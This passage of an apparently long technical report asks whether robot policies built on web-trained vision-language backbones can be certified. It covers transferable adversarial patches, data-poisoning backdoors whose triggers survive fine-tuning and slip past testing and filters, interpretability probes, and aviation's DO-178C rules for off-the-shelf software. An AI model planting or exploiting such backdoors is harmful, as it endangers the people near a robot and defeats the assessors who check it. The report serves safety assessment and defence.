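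Patches did more harm when they were made on a model related to OpenVLA. A patch made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its image encoder, cut OpenVLA's success rate to 43.8%. One made on PaliGemma, which shares neither, did no more harm than noise (48.7%).

This is good evidence that one flaw in a backbone can affect several policies built on it. A factory that buys robots from two makers to avoid a shared failure may gain less than it expects if both makers started from the same vision-language model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) makes a similar point about finished policies. If a robot maker fine-tunes a public policy, an adversarial patch made on the original will probably work on the fine-tuned version too, even if the maker keeps its parameters and recordings secret.

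π0.5 hardly reacted to the patches. Pang and colleagues offer two explanations: robot training changed much of PaliGemma, and the repeated steps of flow matching smooth out disturbances. They did not test the two separately. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also found that a patch made on OpenVLA was much harder to transfer to π0 than to OpenVLA's own variants.

Some patches make the network misjudge where the robot's own arm is, but the joint sensors measure the arm's position independently. The 2026 defence study detects attacks by comparing the two positions, and its method also improved task success while a patch was in view.

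Pang and colleagues note that hiding which backbone a policy was built from would make their attack much harder. But an assessor also needs to know the backbone, because one collection of patches per backbone could be used to test every policy built from it. If a robot maker keeps the backbone secret for security reasons, the assessor cannot run that test.

### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or an object. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to data that a developer will later collect.

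An attacker may need only a few examples to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

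Poisoning the training text with 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

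The figure of 250 does not carry over directly to a robot's backbone, because it comes from models that processed only text. Vision-language training pairs images with text, and encoders such as SigLIP learn by matching the two rather than by predicting the next word, so the number could be larger or smaller. A trigger in a robot would also have to affect motion, and no action head exists during web training.

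Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, and this finding may carry over. It also held for fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

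### Whether a trigger survives robot training

Published results disagree on whether training a robot on clean data removes a trigger. *BadVLA* (2025) reported that, in one test, its trigger still worked 98.2% of the time after fine-tuning on new tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tried the same method on OpenVLA and reported an average effectiveness of 31.7% after fine-tuning.

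Zhou and colleagues' own triggers survived clean fine-tuning much better. Afterward they were still 95.3% effective on OpenVLA in simulation, 85.9% on π0.5, and 79.8% on a real Franka arm. Effectiveness means how far task success fell when the trigger, such as a blue mug, was in the scene, adjusted for any loss of normal performance. The real-arm result rests on a weak baseline, because even the clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks there.

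The difference came from where the trigger was in the network. Fine-tuning changed the image encoder, the projector and the language model 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the action head. Triggers in the parts that barely changed survived, while those in the parts that changed most were only 10.8% effective after fine-tuning. An accidental fault in the backbone could well persist for the same reason.

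Ordinary testing would not have caught these triggers. Without the trigger in view, the altered OpenVLA policy completed 95.0% of its simulated tasks, compared with 96.4% for the clean one. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left the trigger at least 87% effective.

Zhou and colleagues planted their triggers in policies that could already control a robot, then imitated a customer's shorter fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues' view that robot training changed much of PaliGemma concerns an earlier stage, the long training that turned it into π0.5, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show whether a trigger from web data would survive that longer training.

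The attacker also controlled the policy's parameters before release, which differs from poisoning the web. A robot maker can guard against a tampered copy by checking that the downloaded file matches the one the developer published, but this check won't detect a fault that was already in the published file.

Poisoning robot recordings is a more direct way to control a robot's movements. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for a simulated robot. When the trigger was in view, the robot followed the attacker's chosen movement in 86.4% of attempts. It still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. Collections of volunteers' uploads, such as the hobby-arm recordings in MolmoAct2, are an obvious place to check for poisoning.

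Robots built from separate modules have a similar problem. *Robot Collapse* (2024) describes how a compromised vision-language module can pass a false description of the scene to planning and control modules that work correctly. Those modules treat the description as visual evidence and act on it.

### Searching for 250 items in 10 billion

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 items in a web dataset of 10 billion, and the owner lets an assessor read a random sample. The chance that any one item is poisoned is p = 250 / 10,000,000,000, or 0.000000025. The chance that a sample of n items contains at least one poisoned item is

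1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, n must be about 120 million. At one second each, reading that many items would take nearly four years without a break, or about 16 years of full-time work.

That assumes the inspector recognises every poisoned item on sight. An inspector who recognised only one in ten would need a sample of about 1.2 billion items.

A program can scan all 10 billion items for repeated odd phrases, near-identical images, or captions that don't match their pictures, so nobody has to search at random. In the gibberish experiment, every poisoned document contained the same trigger followed by random text, which a filter could probably find. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.

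Filtering has limits too. Souly and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted a behaviour without including examples of it in the training data, so a search for the behaviour would find nothing. Targeted search also requires the whole dataset, and only Google has PaliGemma's.

### Laboratory results and deployed robots

The evidence on attacks comes from laboratories. Pang and colleagues used simulation and still photographs, Zhou and colleagues used simulation and a laboratory arm, and Souly and colleagues used language models. None of them reports a planted trigger or a hostile pattern in a deployed robot. The robustness failures are more likely to matter in daily use, because people knock cameras and lenses get dirty, but the robustness scores also come from simulation.

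A failed task is also different from an injury. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ANNIE* that an attack that only makes a robot stall may not be a safety violation. They base their definition of a violation on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The definition covers coming too close to a person with a dangerous tool, moving too fast, and touching a forbidden object. Their attacks caused violations in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the category. They also demonstrated the attack on physical robots.

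However, the policies they attacked, ACT and Baku, do not contain a large web-trained backbone. The experiments on inherited patches and surviving triggers did use such backbones, but measured failed tasks rather than dangerous movements. None of these teams followed a fault from web data, through robot training, to a movement that could hurt someone.

The lack of reported incidents is only weak reassurance. Outside a laboratory, a robot that fails whenever a blue mug is on the table would simply seem unreliable, and an investigator would have little reason to suspect the mug.

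## Why nobody can write a specification for what the backbone passes on

An assessor could test a backbone directly for many of these faults if it had a written specification of what its output should be, as most machine components do. Such a specification, which engineers call an assume-guarantee specification or a contract, states assumptions about what the component will receive and guarantees about what it will then produce.

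### What a contract lets an integrator do

A component meets a contract (A, G) if every input that satisfies the assumption A leads to an output that satisfies the guarantee G. For the speed monitor on a robot arm, the guarantee is the requirement to cut power within a tenth of a second. The assumption might be that a speed reading arrives every 10 milliseconds and is accurate to within 2%.

Contracts let an integrator check a chain of components without inspecting their internals. The check passes if the sensor's guarantee implies the monitor's assumption and the monitor's guarantee implies the brake's assumption. The integrator can also replace the monitor with a competitor's that meets the same contract. In a VLA, the backbone's guarantee would have to imply the action head's assumption, so someone would have to state both in terms of the numbers that pass between them.

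A learned component can have a contract. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and other software confirms a detection from 12 successive outputs. The safety analysis rates loss of the warning as minor, so the warning may be lost about once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides up that allowance, assumes two signs per flight, and arrives at a target of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

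This target limits how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. For example, if confirmation takes six detections out of 12 and the images are independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target. Successive images of one sign are similar, so a real limit would probably have to be stricter.

The derivation works because anyone can check whether an image contains a No Entry sign without knowing how the network works. Pai writes f for the trained network and g for the true function from images to answers, and calls f correct when it agrees with g. A backbone inside a robot policy has no such g, because nobody can look at a kitchen and work out which 2,048 numbers should describe one patch of it.

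### The same robot with different numbers

A short proof shows that there are no correct numbers for the backbone to pass on. Let h be the vector that the backbone passes on. The action head first multiplies h by a weight matrix W, and everything it does afterwards depends on h only through Wh.

Now choose any invertible matrix R, which is a way of mixing and rescaling the numbers that another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Change the backbone so that it outputs Rh instead of h, and replace the head's matrix W with WR⁻¹. The head now computes

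(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = W(R⁻¹R)h = Wh.

The result is the same as before for every image and instruction, so the robot moves in the same way.

For example, suppose the backbone outputs h = (3, 1) and the head's weights are W = (2, −1), so Wh = 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Let R add the second number to the first and double the second. The backbone then outputs (4, 2), the head's weights become (2, −1.5), and the result is still 2·4 − 1.5·2 = 5.

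Suppose a specification required the first number in h to exceed 2.5 whenever a person is in view. An R that reversed the sign of that number would make the backbone fail this requirement, although the robot would behave exactly as before. For any two nonzero vectors, some R turns one into the other, so no individual number in h has a meaning of its own to specify.

Real networks complicate the proof a little. Many of them rescale a vector to a standard length before multiplying it by weights. In those networks, R must be a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged. That still leaves many choices for R, since a rotation of 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million independent angles. π0's action expert takes weighted averages of the backbone's values before applying its own weights. The proof still works because averaging the values and then applying R gives the same result as applying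 R first. The backbone's later layers also read those values, so those layers need the same correction.

In conventional software, two programmers could store a speed in different units, but they agree on a convention, write it down and build to it. Training a VLA involves no such agreement, because the action head learns to read whatever numbers the backbone produces. An engineer could record those numbers for one finished policy, but the record would only describe that policy and would give no standard for judging its backbone or any other.

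Changing R preserves some properties of a set of vectors. If one weighted sum of a vector's numbers separates scenes with a person from scenes without one, another weighted sum will separate them after the change. Distances between vectors generally change, which is a problem for several of the substitutes that researchers have tried.

### No single place to attach a contract

A specification also needs a defined boundary, but π0's action expert reads the backbone at all 18 layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies five VLAs that connect the backbone to action generation in different ways. π0.5's expert reads every layer, as π0's does. SmolVLA's expert alternates between reading the backbone and processing its own action tokens. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert. The vectors inside the five policies range in length from 480 to 4,096 numbers.

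Grant and colleagues also tested what each part contributes. In four of the five policies, editing the activations (the internal vectors) on the vision-language side restored the right goal when the robot had no instruction. Replacing activations in π0.5's action expert with those from another task made the robot follow that task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, regardless of the scene. In a similar experiment on a real arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the robot went to the old position in all 50 trials.

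The backbone apparently passes on a goal, and the expert supplies the coordinates. A specification could naturally start from this division, but the division is not sharp. In π0.5, a simple readout identified the goal correctly 76.4% of the time from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert.

### Testing the backbone on chosen scenes

The simplest substitute for a specification is a list of scenes with the required response to each. The response has to be something with a right answer, such as the backbone's reply to a question. It can't be a reference vector, because of R.

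*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much then depends on the list. Zhou edited photographs of 355 construction scenes so that the same worker stood near an excavator or well away from it. Zhou then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had used as a robot backbone, whether the worker was at risk of being struck. The model answered "hazard" for 85% of scenes with a nearby worker, 76% with a distant worker and 11% with no worker.

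If the safe examples in a test set were all empty sites, the model would get 87% right, averaged over dangerous and safe scenes. If they all showed distant workers, it would get 54%, barely better than guessing. The weakness also appeared in unedited photographs, where the model recognized only 8 of 70 safe scenes as safe. To cover this weakness, whoever writes the list has to think of distant workers in advance.

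The list also has to be long. To show with 95% confidence that a component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, the rate in Pai's example, a tester needs about 15,000 independent cases without a miss. That is feasible for one kind of sign, but for a general-purpose robot the tester would need a comparable set for every object and situation that affects safety.

### Probing for a person

A probe is a small program that reads one fact from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. Some weighted sum will still work after any change of R, so an assessor could reasonably require that a probe can detect whether a person is in view.

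Zhou's probe for whether a worker was present scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on Qwen2.5-VL. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random scene with a worker above a random scene without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another probe, for whether the worker was near or far, reached 0.82. The model's own answers reached 0.68, so it had information about distance that it wasn't using.

This model would meet a requirement to represent people, yet it raises a false alarm for about three in four distant workers. A robot could have the opposite and more dangerous fault, in which the backbone represents a person but the action head doesn't use that information. Zhou tested the vision-language model alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether robots have this fault.

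Probes can still help. When Zhou used the near-or-far probe to correct the model's answers, the share of safe scenes the model cleared rose from 36% to 58%, and it missed no more dangerous scenes than before. But this probe was trained on edited pictures, and its AUROC fell to 0.52 on unedited photographs. The probe for a worker's presence did much better on unedited photographs, finding the worker in 96.4% of them.

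Researchers have also probed robot policies, though for other facts. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes two probes for each of 33 layers in OpenVLA. The probes cover 224 statements about objects, such as whether one is behind another, and 12 about the robot's actions. This vocabulary is promising for tabletop work, but none of the statements is about a person.

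In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to π0.5's activations during successful demonstrations to estimate how much of the task remains. A monitor uses this estimate while the robot works and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind schedule.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.788 on simulated tasks and 0.78 on real ones. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, it would assign the successful run the higher failure score about one time in five. It also detects only delay, so it would not flag a robot that hit someone while on schedule.

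### Dictionaries of concepts

Dictionary learning tries to describe the whole vector instead of one fact about it. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to name the directions, for example by finding one that is active mainly when the robot handles a bowl. A specification could refer to these names if they were reliable.

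Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on the five VLAs. Each autoencoder had four or eight times as many directions as the activation vector had numbers, and used 64 of them at a time. They identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. They tested whether an autoencoder had captured what the policy needed by replacing the policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the robot attempt its tasks.

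One kind of dictionary reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, yet task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. This dictionary averaged the activations for all 50 actions in a block, which removed the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Dictionaries that kept the actions separate preserved most of the task success. Other policies responded differently, as the table of success rates shows.

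| Policy | Dictionary keeps actions separate | Dictionary averages the actions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

The method explains part of this, since the loss on OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers inserted the reconstruction differently. The π0.5 result also concerns activations inside the action expert, not the backbone's output. It still suggests that a description can cover 95% of a vector and leave out what the robot needs.

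The names given to the directions are uncertain too. Switching off a single direction had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, apparently because several directions carry the same concept. Some of the directions represented general movements.

A dictionary of concepts can be useful without being complete. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to stop robots from carrying out harmful instructions. For each concept, such as "gasoline" or "knife", a language model wrote sample instructions and assigned a harm score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the instructions through the policy and recorded the main direction in which its activations varied. While the robot works, a program estimates how active each concept is. If the weighted total for harmful concepts exceeds a threshold, the program weakens the riskiest ones before the activations reach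 the action head.

They tested this on harmful instructions, such as putting a gasoline can on a stove. The success rate on them fell from 84.7% to 7.8% with OpenVLA and from 86.3% to 9.1% with π0.5. Success on harmless tasks dropped by less than three percentage points.

The dictionary worked less well on a benchmark it wasn't made for. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL, harmful instructions succeeded 73.4% of the time without protection, 10.9% with a dictionary made for that benchmark, and 27.6% with a dictionary made for a different one.

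An assessor could check a requirement that the harm total stay below a threshold. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only anticipated hazards and does not deal with failures of perception. If a backbone does not register a child, the method has no harmful concept to weaken.

Both kinds of dictionary also depend on distances between vectors, which R can change. Two backbones that produce identical robot motions could therefore yield different dictionaries, and one backbone might fail a specification written for the other.

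### Limiting how far the output can move

Another approach avoids naming concepts and limits how sharply the output can respond. For any two images x and y, the requirement would be

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where the bars measure the size of a difference and L is a fixed number. A small L would rule out violent reactions to a reflection or a small adversarial patch.

L has no fixed meaning for the latent representation. If R multiplies every number in the representation by 10, L becomes ten times larger but the robot behaves as before. The limit therefore has to apply to the robot's motion, and so to the whole policy.

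A useful value of L is also hard to prove. A simple method multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. If each of 18 layers could at most double a change, the bound would be 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, which is far too loose to be useful. Policies that choose each movement from a fixed set of steps, as RT-2 and the original OpenVLA do, have no finite L, because a tiny change can switch the choice from one step to the next. Grant and colleagues encountered this problem with OpenVLA. Their dictionaries reproduced 87% to 96% of the variation in its activations, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced task success to zero.

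A small L may not even be desirable. A child's hand at the edge of a 224-pixel image might cover 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, but the robot should react strongly to it. The formula does not distinguish the hand from an adversarial patch of the same size.

### Requirements for the whole policy

Positions, speeds and forces have agreed units, so engineers can write requirements for the whole policy without mentioning h. For example, they could require the tool to stay below 250 millimetres per second whenever a person is within a metre. *SafeVLA-Bench* sets limits of this kind on force and tilt.

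This is the most defensible of the substitutes, but it gives the backbone no certification credit of its own. The evidence applies only to a particular combination of backbone, action head and robot. Engineers can't divide the requirement between the networks, as Pai does between the parts of the warning system, so an assessor who finds a violation may not be able to tell which supplier should fix it. Aviation developers are expected to trace requirements to the software that meets them and to deactivate functions the product does not use. A backbone that can also caption photographs has many unused functions, and nobody can identify the parameters responsible for them.

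A robot maker could give the policy an extra output that has a right answer, such as the distance to the nearest person. Engineers could specify and test this output much as Pai does with the sign detector, then connect it to a speed limiter. But their contract would cover only the person detector, and the rest of the latent representation would still go to the action head without a specification.

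### What interpretability research can offer

Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work inside, offers some hope of eventually supplying the missing specification, but two of the teams best placed to do so have turned to more immediate goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

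Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one method for translating activations into text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on. The researchers used the method to look for hidden problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

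A similar tool for robot policies might show an assessor that a backbone had represented a child as a doll. That would be useful, but the tool would describe a vector the backbone had already produced, whereas a specification has to state beforehand what the vector must contain.

The second half of the method at least suggests an experiment. An engineer could write "a person is reaching in from the left", convert it into a vector, and see whether the action head responds safely. If this worked across many scenes, written sentences could begin to serve as a specification. The vectors would have to be very accurate, though, because π0.5 failed at nearly every task even with a reconstruction that was more than 95% accurate.

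## Aviation's rules for previously developed and off-the-shelf software

Aircraft makers often reuse software from earlier aircraft, known as previously developed software, and buy commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products such as operating systems. A backbone downloaded from Google is also a COTS product. If aviation's rules allow such products without a specification or a full development record, robot makers could use the same method.

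The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognise the software standard DO-178C. It lists objectives, such as having tests that cover every high-level requirement, and more of them apply at higher assurance levels. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level. This circular describes one acceptable route to approval and is not a regulation. EASA's counterpart is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

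### The four cases in section 12.1

Section 12.1 of DO-178C sorts reuse by what is different this time.

| What is different | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| The software itself (12.1.1) | Works out what the modification affects and verifies those parts again |
| The aircraft it goes into (12.1.2) | Reassesses how serious a failure would be there and checks that the old assurance level is high enough |
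| The application, processor or development tools (12.1.3) | Analyses the effect on the code and its interfaces and repeats the relevant tests |
| The required level, or the records are inadequate (12.1.4) | Produces the missing evidence |

In the FAA's procedure, the applicant first reviews how the software has performed in earlier aircraft. The applicant must plan how to resolve any safety-related faults in service, mandatory repair orders, and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new aircraft. The applicant then compares the software's original assurance level with the level the new aircraft requires. If the history is acceptable, the original level is high enough and the software needs no changes, the applicant can reuse the original approval because the evidence for it already exists.

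A company that wants to move an unchanged program from level C to level B has to add tests that cover both outcomes of every decision in the code. If the program moves to a new processor, the applicant always has to rerun at least a minimal set of tests on the new hardware, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers. A robot maker who moves a policy from a graphics card to a smaller chip inside the robot would be in a similar position.

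PaliGemma has no earlier approval to carry over, so only the last case fits it. Section 2.5.3 of DO-178C likewise requires COTS software to satisfy the same objectives as newly developed software. If the supplier's records fall short, the applicant must add to them until they are sufficient. A record of past use can sometimes make up for missing evidence, but the applicant must show that the record is relevant and long enough.

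### Rebuilding the records from finished software

Section 12.1.4 lets an applicant regenerate missing records by reverse engineering. The standard defines this as developing higher-level software data from existing software data (Rierson, *Reverse Engineering*). It usually means reading source code and writing the requirements it appears to meet.

This method can bring open-source software up to level A, the highest assurance level. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a report for the FAA, describes a library of routines that programs written in Ada need to run. The library's source code was publicly available, but it did not come with the records that aviation requires. A company called Verocel produced those records, and the FAA approved the library for use at up to level A on the Boeing 787.

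Romanski and colleagues also analysed 13 Verocel projects totalling about 250,000 lines of code, nearly all at level A or B. Engineers recorded 2,064 problems that they had to fix or justify leaving alone. They found 77% of these by reading and judgement, including 54% while working backwards from the code to its requirements, and the other 23% with tests and coverage tools. The code was already running and had passed informal tests before this work began. Two of the three authors worked for Verocel and every project in the sample won approval, so we can't tell from these figures how often reverse engineering fails, but they are good evidence that it finds real faults as well as producing paperwork.

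Other developers have also used reverse engineering. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014) describes a version that made certification 2.6 times faster, with two third-party libraries as test cases. In a survey by Romanski and colleagues, 18% of certifiers said they reject any project that uses reverse engineering, although developers reported that fewer than 5% of such projects were initially rejected.

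Reverse engineering works when a person can find out what the code is for. Romanski and colleagues want every project to include an expert who knows the intended behaviour, possibly the original programmer, because requirements taken from code alone may record a mistake as intended behaviour. They would also forbid requirements that merely restate the code, because tests based on them would show only that the program behaves as written.

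The program that runs PaliGemma is short and public, and an engineer could reverse engineer it in the usual way, but the parameters can only be restated. "Multiply this vector by the following 2,048 by 16,384 numbers" accurately describes one step, but it is the kind of requirement that Romanski and colleagues would reject. Google's engineers could explain why they chose the network's structure and training data, but they could not provide the missing expert knowledge, because they did not choose the individual parameter values and don't know what each one is for.

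### Ground systems and electronic hardware

DO-278A is the companion standard for ground systems such as air traffic control, where COTS products are common. It adds objectives for planning the use of a COTS product, acquiring it and controlling its versions. The buyer compares the product's functions with what the system needs, and the supplier's records with what the standard requires. The buyer must make up for any gaps, for instance with more tests, service experience or limits on which functions the system uses.

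This process suits a database that has a good manual but whose design documents are secret. It is less useful for a backbone, because the buyer must start with a list of what the product should do, and nobody can write such a list for the vectors that the backbone passes to the action head.

Of aviation's rules, those for electronic hardware come closest to accepting a component whose design the applicant cannot inspect. Under DO-254, the hardware standard, the applicant can verify a bought chip as part of the equipment that contains it, because the chip's design data is usually unavailable. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel note in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that for a commercial off-the-shelf processor, the assurance work on the software it runs also covers the processor's core.

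The FAA has since added to these rules with *AC 20-152A* (2022), which sets separate objectives for COTS devices and for COTS "intellectual property", meaning ready-made circuit designs that the applicant builds into a custom chip. The applicant has to plan how to meet these objectives and submit the plan for certification. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* contains matching guidance, and EASA accepts an alternative method only if it ensures an equivalent level of safety.

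Hardware engineers can use a chip without its design records because they still have its specification. Its data sheet sets out what each instruction does and the voltages and temperatures at which the chip works, and the manufacturer usually publishes a list of known errors. An engineer can check whether a planned use is within those limits, and a test that gives the wrong answer reveals a fault. A backbone's model card may list intended uses and benchmark scores, but it can't specify which vector is right for a given scene. This difference weakens the case a robot maker might make that a backbone is like a chip, so testing the whole robot should be enough.

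### Taking PaliGemma through DO-178C

Suppose the maker of a robot based on π0 asked a certifier to accept PaliGemma under section 12.1.4, and they went through the required evidence in the usual order.

The plans would cause little difficulty, because the robot maker can write down how it will test the backbone, control versions and deal with faults. Dmitriev and colleagues find no difference in planning between conventional software and machine learning, provided the plans cover the special problems of a neural network. The maker can't recreate plans for work Google has already finished, but it can describe honestly what is missing. Romanski and colleagues warn that certifiers who discover undisclosed reverse engineering late in a project may refuse approval.

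The first difficulty is that nobody can write requirements for the seven million numbers that π0 reads. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that engineers cannot describe in words every way a runway might look, so they collect millions of images and hope that these complete the requirements. By that reasoning, PaliGemma's closest equivalent to a requirements document is its training data, which Google has not released.

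Traceability means that someone can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible for a network's parameters, since a training program sets them automatically and people can't tell what functions they perform by reading them. One proposed substitute is to trace the data. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) recommend recording every change to the training data and labels, including for open-source pretrained models. The Allen Institute could provide many of these records for the later training of MolmoAct2, but only Google could provide them for PaliGemma.

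Full code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and means almost nothing. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of a network's code. Engineers measure coverage to find code that the tests never reached, since it may contain a function nobody asked for. In the backdoor experiments, the same code ran whether or not the blue mug was in view, so full coverage would not have revealed the trigger.

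DO-178C also has rules for code that the product does not need. The FAA's guide describes "extraneous" code as any code that nobody can trace to a requirement. Applied literally, that description would include every parameter in PaliGemma.

A small part of the backbone is easy to identify as unused. π0's action expert uses the keys and values in Gemma's last layer, but nothing in the policy uses what that layer computes afterwards. An engineer could therefore remove the layer's three large matrices, about 100 million parameters, without changing the robot's motion. The unused captioning ability is harder to remove because it depends on earlier layers that the robot also needs.

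The configuration records are better, because the robot maker can archive the downloaded file, note its version and check that every robot contains an identical copy. These steps are enough to reproduce the robot's software, but not the backbone's training. To make the training reproducible, Durand and colleagues would want the training data, the starting parameters, the random seeds, the hardware and software versions and the training logs.

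The missing items could matter at the final conformity review, when DO-178C requires that someone can regenerate the program from archived source code. According to the FAA's guide, this requirement now also covers "parameter data item" files, which change what a program does without changing its code. A file of network parameters fits that description well. If a certifier treated it as one, the robot maker would have to explain why nobody outside Google can regenerate it.

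Finally, DO-178C requires the applicant to evaluate unresolved problem reports for previously developed software and judge whether they matter in the new use. Each report needs enough detail to assess the possible effect on safety. For a backbone, the robot maker could compile a partial list from the model card, public complaints and published research, such as the work on adversarial patches, but it would not know what Google has found internally. It also couldn't fix a fault by editing a line of code, because correcting a network usually requires more training, which can change its behaviour elsewhere.

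### Whether a low assurance level avoids the problem

DO-178C requires much less at level D, which applies when a software failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 verification objectives in the standard, and their tables show only nine of them at level D. They argue that a neural network can meet all the level D objectives that apply to it without any change to the rules.

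The argument depends on treating training as part of systems engineering rather than software development. The systems engineers write requirements in ordinary language, train a network to meet them and hand the network to the software team. The network then replaces the low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace, review or understand the parameters. The team still has to test the finished program against the written requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs, on the computer that will run it.

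Dmitriev and colleagues show that the standard doesn't require anyone to understand the parameters at this level, and they don't claim that anyone can. Their reasoning is sound for the case they had in mind, a network that an aviation company trains for one task, but their assumptions only partly fit a web-trained backbone.

These rules assume that the network stops learning before it enters service. A downloaded backbone meets this condition if the robot maker leaves it unchanged. A model that runs on its provider's computers may not, since the provider can replace it at any time.

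They also limit their study to supervised learning, in which each training example includes the right answer. Robot demonstrations fit this reasonably well, but much of a backbone's web training does not. The mismatch probably matters little, because none of the level D objectives depends on the training method.

A more serious mismatch is that their developers train the network to meet written requirements, whereas Google trained PaliGemma before π0 existed, so no robot requirement can have guided the work. The robot maker could get around this by treating the whole policy as the component. It would write requirements for the robot's behaviour, fine-tune the policy to meet them and test the result. Level D testing does not cover the policy's internals, so the backbone's origin would hardly matter. The certifier would then accept the policy, giving PaliGemma no assurance credit of its own.

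The weakest point is the treatment of parameter data files. Level D includes an objective that any such file be correct and complete, and the applicant would have to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that this is impossible for a large network, and they avoid the objective by assuming that developers will build the parameters into the program. π0's roughly 3.3 billion parameters normally come in separate files. A robot maker could perhaps compile them into the program, but a certifier might reasonably ask why that should remove the duty to check them.

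The abnormal-input tests could also be hard to pass, given how often π0.5 failed under the disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR*. A robot maker would have to reduce those failures or write requirements that exclude many of the conditions a general-purpose robot is likely to face.

In practice, the FAA has looked at training even at level D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The FAA agreed on a way to approve it through an issue paper, a document that settles how existing rules apply to something new. Collins described the training data, how it collected and prepared the data, and the tools and settings it used for training. It also supplied test results. Being only one part of a larger system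 did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

A robot maker using PaliGemma could not give a comparable account of the model's training on web data. The Collins network was also easier to assess because it replaced a conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the engineers correct answers to check it against.

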